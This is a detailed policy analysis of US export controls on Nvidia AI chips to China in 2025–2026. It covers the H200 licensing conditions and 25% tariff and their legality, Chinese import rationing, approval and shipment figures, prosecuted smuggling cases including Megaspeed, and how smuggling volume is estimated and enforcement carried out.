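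The performance limits alone would not keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation out of China. The B200 consists of two large dies, and a chip with only one would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second, comfortably under both limits. BIS's summary of the rule says that eligible chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which would exclude a new half-size Blackwell. But the regulatory text doesn't include that condition, so the cap on volume is the real obstacle to a chip designed for China.

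### The conditions on a sale

**The volume cap** limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The preamble seems to count units and the regulatory text counts TPP, which comes to the same thing for a single model. A chip sold only in China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. (The January rule probably does not govern the H20, because that chip falls outside 3A090.)

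The cap is based on American sales from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send 500,000 to China in total, not 500,000 each year. As American buyers move on to newer chips, the cap nearly stops rising.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could easily certify this for H200s already in stock, but less easily for new ones, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes. Yet Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it would add production capacity for the H200. BIS promises to check such certifications "routinely", but it is hard to verify what a factory would otherwise have made.

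An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test the chips in the United States. It takes a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the application. This guards against a seller shipping more powerful chips than the license allows, which is a modest risk with a mass-produced Nvidia chip. The testing requirement also forces the chips to enter the United States, where the government can charge the tariff.

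**Customer checks** are split between the exporter and the buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, and must list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Military and intelligence users are barred, as are companies on the Entity List.

A buyer that rents out the chips also may not share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not have intended this, and it would struggle to prove which chips Alibaba had used.

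### How the 25% tariff works

Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. In the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), he justifies the tariff by citing America's dependence on foreign chips. The body of the proclamation does not refer to China.

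TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. If Nvidia shipped it directly to China, BIS would review the license application with a presumption of denial, because the easier review covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore brings the chip to the United States, pays 25% of its customs value, has the shipment tested and sends it on to China.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, repairs, start-ups, consumers, civil industry and the public sector from the duty, so it applies to little except chips that will soon be re-exported. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

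Companies can also usually avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which is treated as outside US customs territory for duty purposes, and exporting them from there. BIS prevented this by requiring the tests to take place inside the customs territory. The two documents fit together too closely for the tariff to have caught chips bound for China by accident.

*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) describes the payment as a 25% cut of revenue under the January BIS rule. That rule has no payment provision. The payment is a 25% tariff on the chip's declared import value, which can differ from its final price. The tariff on a chip declared at $30,000 is $7,500.

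### Whether the payments are legal

Critics of both arrangements cite the Constitution, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has enforced this ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance premiums for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge rose with the cargo's value and did not match the cost of the services provided. Critics also cite the Export Control Reform Act, which prohibits fees in connection with export license applications.

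The 15% revenue share seems to conflict with both the constitutional ban on export taxes and the statutory ban on license application fees, because the companies promised money and the government issued licenses. The defenders' best argument is that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the constitutional ban may not apply. They can also argue that a share of later revenue is different from a fee for handling an application. Nvidia's agreement to pay is a weaker defense, because the government generally cannot use a license to extract a payment that it has no power to demand.

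The government's legal position is stronger for the H200. Although the chip is exported from an American state, the government collects the money when the chip enters the country, and the Constitution allows duties on imports. The Supreme Court has also read section 232, the law behind the tariff, broadly enough to uphold fees on imported oil in 1976. Because the tariff is due whether or not BIS has issued a license, it is also harder to argue that it is a fee on the license application.

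The remaining objection is that a tax can fall on exports without being called an export tax. The Court has allowed taxes on exported goods when the same tax applied to goods sold at home, as with a tax on cheese in 1904. The chip tariff, by contrast, exempts nearly all domestic uses, and BIS requires the import that triggers it. A law firm's analysis on JD Supra (2026) describes the December announcement as allowing sales "in exchange for a 25% fee". A judge who looks at the tariff's effect would see something close to an export tax, but in form it is an import duty with exemptions, and courts have rarely second-guessed a president's findings under section 232.

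So the tariff is easier to defend in court than the revenue share, but a court could still strike it down. An importer could challenge it by suing for a refund in the Court of International Trade. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates to sue, but they had asked for these sales and had little to gain from challenging the terms.

### How Beijing rationed the H200

China's government spent as long considering the H200 as Washington had. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, citing The Information, says officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December 2025 how many chips they wanted and what for. One proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. In mid-January, as the American rule came out, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in. Nvidia had planned to deliver H200s by the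 Lunar New Year, but none had arrived by May.

Beijing loosened its position in the summer. In July The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should favor Chinese processors for running them, with total approvals perhaps below 200,000. In August Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first shipments (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

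Protecting domestic chip makers explains this pattern better than fear of backdoors does. If officials believed that American chips had hidden off switches, they would have little reason to allow their use in training, which is Chinese developers' most valuable work. Training is also where Chinese chips are weakest. The H20 was mainly good at running finished models, a job Beijing wanted to keep for Huawei and its domestic rivals, which would help explain why it fared worse than the H200.

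By November, Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Another source said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Chinese buyers still wanted the H200. At the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to face such prices if they could freely collect the chips from Hong Kong.

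### How many chips Washington approved

Nvidia and AMD applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures on 19 November 2026, although companies normally expect BIS to keep licensing data confidential.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) also lists about 75,000 from each manufacturer for ByteDance, and 75,000 AMD chips for the ride-hailing company Didi. BIS was probably capping each buyer at 75,000 chips per supplier, since the number recurs so often. The data mark these orders as "not shipped".

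Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales; the Pentagon added the other three in June. Being on the list does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. But the rule relies on BIS being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones, and two parts of the US government evidently made that distinction differently.

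### How many chips Nvidia sold

Shipments were far below the approvals. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Kessler was including Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Sales picked up after that. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from its Hopper generation to China. Many reports treat this as H200 revenue, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say how much of it came from the H200. Assuming that all of it did, and that Nvidia charged $30,000 a chip:

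$$\frac{2{,}400{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000} = 80{,}000 \text{ chips}, \qquad 80{,}000 \times 15{,}832 \approx 1.27 \text{ billion TPP}$$

Nvidia does not publish its prices, so the $30,000 is an assumption between two reported figures. Reuters reported in late December 2025 that Nvidia meant to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip. The mainland server price in CNA's report implies about $300,000 for eight chips in autumn 2025, or $37,500 each, including the rest of the server and a middleman's profit. The revenue would correspond to about 89,000 chips at the lower price and 64,000 at the higher. A Chinese university was paying 437,350 yuan a card, or about $65,000, in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That price reflects the shortage inside China and is weak evidence of what Nvidia charged.

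An estimate of 80,000 chips fits the report that several companies had received about 10,000 each. That is less than a tenth of what BIS had approved for the two manufacturers, but at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 80,000 H200s in one cluster could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in just over five weeks. A company with 10,000 would need nearly ten months.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the previous quarter, the first in which Beijing allowed any, were less than 1% of its data-center revenue, so it had booked less than $3.4 billion in the two quarters together. Six hundred thousand would also be nearly all the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, and the volume cap would require American sales of at least 1.2 million chips. Nvidia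 may still have owned most of the stock and so not yet have counted the revenue. Otherwise, the 600,000 figure is probably too high.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she also did not say whether the halt was permanent.

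Kress also said that the company's forecast included no such sales. Nvidia's August forecast had assumed no data-center chip revenue from China too, and the company then sold $2.4 billion of the chips there, so only the announcement that shipments had stopped was new.

One possible explanation for the halt is political. Huang, the main advocate of these sales, had resigned five days earlier, and BIS had released the remote access rule the day before. On the day of the halt, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. A simpler, commercial explanation is that Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong while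 Beijing was keeping them there. That could account for a pause, but the blockage had lasted for months without Nvidia announcing one, so the timing suggests that politics played a part.

The halt cost Nvidia little. The licensed sales were 2.2% of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter, and about half of what it had earned from the H20 in the last quarter before the ban. The decision applies only to Nvidia. BIS has kept its case-by-case policy. When asked about its own approvals, AMD said only that it complies with the law.

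Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to a weaker product that complies with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. If Nvidia delivers them and Beijing lets them in, the orders would be worth over fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in its best quarter under the H200 policy.

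## Smuggling: the known cases and the estimates of its size

Some chips reach China without a license. US prosecutors have described schemes involving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, although most of their claims are still unproven. Researchers' estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the movement of an exported item to an unauthorized buyer, place or use. Flying a server from a Malaysian warehouse to Shenzhen without a license is a clear example. But Chinese companies have also obtained American chips, or the use of them, in ways that were lawful or widely thought to be lawful, and press reports often group these with smuggling.

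Renting is the most common source of confusion. BIS now treats a large unlicensed rental as an unauthorized change of use, which makes it a kind of diversion. It still makes sense to count rentals separately, because the chips never reach China.

Nvidia could also lawfully sell China chips that fell below the thresholds, such as the H20 before April 2025. In August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, the Financial Times reported that Chinese firms were stockpiling Nvidia chips and had ordered $5 billion of them. Chips that arrived before the restrictions took effect are legal to own and still work.

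An A800 in a Chinese data center is no sign of smuggling. An H100 is much stronger evidence, because the United States restricted it before Nvidia was shipping it in volume. A B200 is too, because Nvidia has never had general permission to sell it in China. An H200 was equally strong evidence until 2026, when the first licensed ones arrived.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In the best-documented American case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came by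 wire from China.

Court documents that The Wire China examined show that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. That is about $23,200 a chip. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 6,900 chips, but fewer may have arrived because the total includes attempts.

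Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that associates of Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, bought chips through straw purchasers who claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no license. Prosecutors say that workers at several US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers listed the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips, told them not to mention China, and helped invent a story to get detained goods released.

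Federal agents arrested Yuan in November 2025 and Gong in December, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026. The US attorney presented the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The announcement doesn't help Hsu legally, because the chips still needed a license that he did not have, but it seemed inconsistent with the Justice Department's language about "the building blocks of AI superiority."

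### The Florida and California cases

Two smaller cases from 2025 involved much the same methods. In August, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals who ran a company in El Monte, California, with exporting chips to China without licenses since October 2022. They allegedly founded the company shortly after the first controls came out. The company shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a $1 million payment in January 2024.

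In November, prosecutors in Florida charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals over exports through a Tampa company whose name suggested a real-estate business. The indictment covers 400 A100s that allegedly went to China through third countries between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

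These quantities would not matter much to a company training frontier models. Four hundred A100s have a combined TPP of about 2 million, a sixth of what a Chinese company can now rent from a data center abroad without triggering the remote access rule. Such quantities could still be very useful to a university laboratory or a weapons institute.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment in a much larger case. It charges three people connected with Supermicro, a California server maker, according to The Washington Times (2026). They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and US national; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Taiwanese national who was the company's general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese national whom prosecutors call a "fixer". All three are charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods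 and to defraud the United States.

Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan allegedly delivered the servers to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, quoted by CFO Dive, that company then had a logistics firm repack them in "unmarked boxes to conceal their content" and send them to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers held H200 and B200 chips.

Prosecutors say the conspirators filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to show inspectors. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, moved them, and packed the replicas into the manufacturer's boxes (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). The replicas also had to get past Supermicro's own compliance staff. Fortune (2026) reported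 that surveillance cameras had filmed the relabeling.

Converge Digest gives $2.5 billion as the value of the server purchases between 2024 and 2025, though many headlines give it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million of those servers, assembled in America, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The timing of these shipments may be linked to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted shipments to Southeast Asia from 15 May. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, or $37,500 a chip, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips and $2.5 billion about 67,000.

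Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang was still a fugitive in March. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which put Liaw and Chang on leave.

| Case | What it concerns | Rough number of chips | Status, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | 6,900 | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | Relabeled Nvidia chips | No total given | Charged, December 2025 |
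| California company | Chips sent through Singapore and Malaysia | No total given | Charged, August 2025 |
| Florida company | A100s, plus H100 and H200 shipments that agents stopped | 400 A100s shipped | Charged, November 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | $510 million of servers in a few weeks, out of $2.5 billion purchased | 13,600, out of 67,000 | Charged, March 2026 |

In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that another Californian was arrested in 2026 over more than $300 million of chips. That would be about 8,000 chips at the same assumed price.

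### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors rely on ordinary fraud law. On 27 February 2025 they charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. The transactions, worth about $390 million, involved Dell and Supermicro servers that went on to Malaysia. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said police had acted on an anonymous tip and not at another government's request, according to Fortune (2025). He declined to link the case to DeepSeek or any other Chinese buyer.

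*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, puts the total charged by July 2026 at four people and four companies. The offenses carry up to 20 years in prison. The ministry reported no convictions. A conviction would show that a defendant had deceived a supplier. It would not by itself show that the servers ended up in China, which the police have had trouble establishing in the related Megaspeed case.

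### What Megaspeed bought and rented out

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, went in about three years from an idle subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group to Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, when its parent sold it to a British Virgin Islands company named after Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident better known as Alice Huang. She joined the board and renamed the company the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang’s other business*.

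The company's history made it valuable. According to a Financial Times investigation, reprinted in The Business Times as *Alice Huang's links to the chip underworld*, Nvidia wanted customers of this kind to provide at least three years of corporate records and proof that their owners and managers were not majority Chinese. 7Road International had the records. In November 2023, Huang left the board and the company passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore firm only weeks old. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale. The change of owner came within weeks of BIS announcing that it would look at where a buyer's ultimate parent was based. The timing may be a coincidence, but it would have been useful for a company with Chinese backers.

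By November 2025 Megaspeed had brought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia, including at least 136,000 processors, according to customs records cited in Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. Some were Blackwell chips. The company put its hardware in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented it out. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The short seller Culper Research, which profits if share prices fall, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, had pledged equipment to an Alibaba purchasing arm the same month.

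Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue was $294 million, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Oddly, the company recorded less than $1 million of cash spent on investments that year. Lenders or suppliers may have paid for most of the hardware, or the company may have recorded its purchases elsewhere in the accounts.

If Megaspeed had sold a billion dollars' worth of chips to Chinese buyers in 2024 and booked the sales, its revenue should have been several times higher than $294 million. But that revenue also looks low for a rental business with $3 billion of assets. An H100 rented around the clock at $2 an hour brings in $17,520 a year, so $294 million is a full year's rent on about 16,800 chips. At the average price in the customs records, $3 billion would buy nearly 89,000 chips. Late deliveries and slow installation could explain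 much of the gap, and so could unrecorded sales. The filings may also omit some of the subsidiaries' earnings.

### Who is investigating Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That year, a US official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to the New York Times report summarized in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. Officials also noticed that the company had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, as Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025. Comparing imports with data center capacity is sensible because chips in use need power. At about 760 H100s per megawatt, 136,000 processors would need some 180 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a shortfall in known capacity can also mean that the chips are in storage or in an undisclosed building.

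In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia argued that the Commerce Department had permitted them. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Both departments confirmed the investigation in November 2026 but did not announce charges.

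In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service had started their own investigation into possible false declarations about servers. According to the ministry, Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed when BIS officers inspected the company, with its consent, on 24 June. Police interviewed Alice Huang that day and took her passport. They wanted to know whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, which they could not determine from records in Singapore alone. The ministry says that Supermicro, which supplied servers, gave only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little.

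In February 2026, the police concluded they had too little evidence that Huang committed an offense over the declarations, and they gave back her passport. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The company and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

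US officials also suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls this a smear, and Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage. Her relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not a relative, made a two-year-old customs matter world news and led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, but it is not evidence of where the chips went.

On 23 November 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Speedmatrix. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved in" diversion (The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*). BIS does not have to prove a violation to list a company, and it does not allege one in the quoted wording. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, called Apex's listing a mistake and said that Apex had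 never diverted controlled chips (Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*).

Chris McGuire, the former US official who had criticized the H200 approvals, said the listing would have "ZERO effect" because BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). That is probably too strong, because the rule already covered 3A090 chips bound for any country, and a license requirement for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand began four days before the listing. His point may be stronger for foreign-made equipment outside 3A090.

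### What nobody has proved about Megaspeed

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and points to inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia. Its chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, says it has hired an American law firm to check its compliance independently, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The inspections are some evidence for Megaspeed's denial, but the Supermicro indictment makes them less reassuring than they would have been a year earlier.

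Megaspeed could have broken American law in several ways, but only one involves smuggling: its chips may have physically gone to China. People familiar with the network told the Financial Times that at least part of the transfer was handled by a man whom US authorities accuse of helping to run Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate under US sanctions. He could not be reached, and a Prince Group spokesperson denied that he had worked for the company or that it had any illicit network. The Straits Times found 13 trade entries in which Megaspeed's Indonesian unit sold equipment to a Hong Kong firm that Alice Huang had owned. The entries do not establish that the deliveries included AI chips, and a single consignment can produce several entries.

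Megaspeed may also have had a Chinese parent. If so, it would have needed licenses for the chips from November 2023, however it used them. Its owner on paper is Singaporean, but Singapore's ministry says Alice Huang was chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers", although she left the board in November 2023. If she or someone she was acting for owned the business, Nvidia's assurance about its shareholders would be much less reassuring.

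The rentals themselves may also have violated export controls. If Alibaba used more than half the computing power at a Megaspeed site, Megaspeed could be liable under BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, even if no chips left Malaysia. This would be easier to prove than smuggling, since the evidence would be in contracts and usage logs.

Reporters have often blurred these possibilities. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate, citing a New York Times report. Cherney, writing for Reuters, said the report described chips in Malaysia and Indonesia that Chinese customers appeared to be using remotely. A year later Tom's Hardware wrote that an October 2025 investigation had claimed Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. Cotton (2025) called the affair "yet another case of diversion".

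### How researchers estimate the total

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. They worked mainly from press reports and other public evidence of individual deals and sellers. The range is wide because they had to judge how much of the trade this evidence missed.

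A month later the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales. It based the report on contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. At $37,500 to $60,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy 17,000 to 27,000 chips, or about 67,000 to 107,000 a year if the pace held. The Financial Times presented the $1 billion as a minimum, so its report is compatible with the CNAS middle figure.

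In November 2026 The Information reported a much larger figure for a single network, at least 240,000 chips worth about $7.5 billion that had gone to China since 2023 through companies connected with Alice Huang. According to Mint's summary of the report, $4.6 billion of this came through Megaspeed and $2 billion through Speedmatrix. The remaining $900 million or so would be purchases by Shanghai Century Litong, a cloud company in China itself.

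The total therefore depends almost entirely on what happened to Megaspeed's hardware. If all of it went on to China, 240,000 is about right, and this network alone supplied some 80,000 chips a year. If it is still in Malaysia and Indonesia serving Alibaba, the total falls to the Shanghai company's purchases, about 29,000 chips at the same average price. Some of those purchases could also be lawful, because the company was founded in June 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 in China. Nobody outside the investigations knows which case is closer to what happened. But Megaspeed was evidently renting out a good deal of hardware, so 240,000 is better read as an upper limit for this network, although the report gives it as a minimum.

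### What biases the estimates

Counts based on court cases must be too low, because they include only smugglers who were caught. Hsu's $160 million, the only amount in the table that a defendant has admitted, is about 5% of the CNAS middle estimate for one year. We also can't scale up from the cases, because nobody knows what fraction of smugglers the authorities catch.

Press reports can understate the amount of smuggling because they miss sellers who stay quiet. They can also overstate it, because a dealer may advertise servers he doesn't have, and a batch that passes through three middlemen can look like three batches. The Information's total may include some double counting if Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, also appears in Megaspeed's import records.

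Dollar figures are also hard to convert into chip counts, because a smuggled chip sells for much more in Shenzhen than in Houston. Dividing a Chinese street value by Nvidia's price overstates the number of chips. The $37,500 used above could easily be wrong by a third for any one case.

People who provide figures on smuggling have reasons to prefer large or small ones. A prosecutor gains from a big seizure, and Nvidia would face tighter rules if officials believed smuggling was common.

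Estimates of smuggling should leave out the gap between what Nvidia sells through Singapore and what stays there. According to Au, in *Can Nvidia afford to lose Jensen Huang?*, Nvidia explains that customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore, so a billing address there reveals little about where the chips went. Au also points out that Nvidia later raised its figure for fiscal 2025 revenue from China by $7.9 billion, close to the $7.5 billion linked to Megaspeed's network. The similarity looks like chance, because the revision came from counting customers by headquarters and Nvidia considered Megaspeed non-Chinese. The $7.5 billion also covers about three years, while the $7.9 billion covers only one.

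### Smuggled and legal supply compared

Analysts put Nvidia's lawful H20 sales to China in 2024 at about a million chips. The CNAS middle figure for smuggled chips is 14% of that by count, but an H100 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20, so the gap is much smaller when measured by TPP. The table assumes that every smuggled chip was an H100 and uses 300,000 for "several hundred thousand".

| Smuggled chips in 2024 | Combined TPP (billions) | Share of a million H20s' TPP |
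|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low) | 0.16 | 7% |
| 140,000 (middle) | 2.2 | 94% |
| 300,000 (high) | 4.7 | about 200% |

At the middle estimate, smugglers brought in about as much raw computing power as Nvidia sold legally. This comparison probably overstates the smuggled computing power a little, since some of the chips were older A100s with a third of the TPP. The 140,000 H100s would have had only about 12% of the H20s' combined memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models. Smuggling therefore mattered far more to Chinese developers for training models than for running them, provided that they could gather enough chips in one place. Chips that arrive a few hundred at a time through different dealers are hard to build into a large cluster.

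No comparable figure exists for the whole trade in 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were roughly 80,000 H200s, more than twice what smugglers would have moved in three months at the rate in CNAS's middle estimate. Yet the asking price of an H200 server in mainland China had about tripled over the preceding year. This suggests that smugglers could not meet the demand, because competition between them should otherwise have held the price down.

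## How the rules are enforced and how a chip's location can be checked

American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor or stop a truck on its way to Shenzhen, so BIS relies first on the companies that sell the hardware and then on a small number of inspections abroad. It also fines or blacklists violators, and the Justice Department prosecutes some of them. Congress is close to requiring exporters to have some way of verifying where their chips are after delivery.

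### What a seller has to check

Before shipping, an exporter has to look for "red flags", BIS's term for signs that something is wrong with an order. The general list includes a buyer who won't explain what the product is for, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a freight forwarder's address given as the final destination. In May 2025, BIS added others for AI chips, such as a data center that can't confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips it is ordering. The exporter can still make the sale, but it has to resolve any red flag first. If it ships without doing so, it can't claim ignorance later.

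The duty continues after delivery. According to Mondaq, nobody may sell, store, finance or service an item they know was exported illegally. If a server maker learns that machines it sold in Singapore are now in Shenzhen, its technicians may not repair them without permission from BIS.

Exporters who are unsure about the rules can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. Lawyers writing for Mondaq complained that the agency's latest budget statement offered nothing to expand this kind of guidance.

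### Inspections abroad

BIS makes two kinds of "end-use checks". In a pre-license check, an officer finds out whether a prospective buyer is what it claims to be. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be.

Officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). WTTL reported that BIS claimed a record 1,500 for the year before. These figures cover everything BIS regulates, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so the number of checks on AI data centers must be much smaller.

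The same amendment listed 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, while Axios (2025) gave 12. To make 1,400 checks, 11 officers would each have to do one every two working days, often in different countries. According to *FY27 BIS Budget*, by the agency's head (Kessler, 2026), BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 and wanted 65. Some of the increase may be new hiring, but Kessler may also have counted staff whom the earlier figures left out. Lokmat Times reported that a congresswoman was still saying "only 11" in February 2026.

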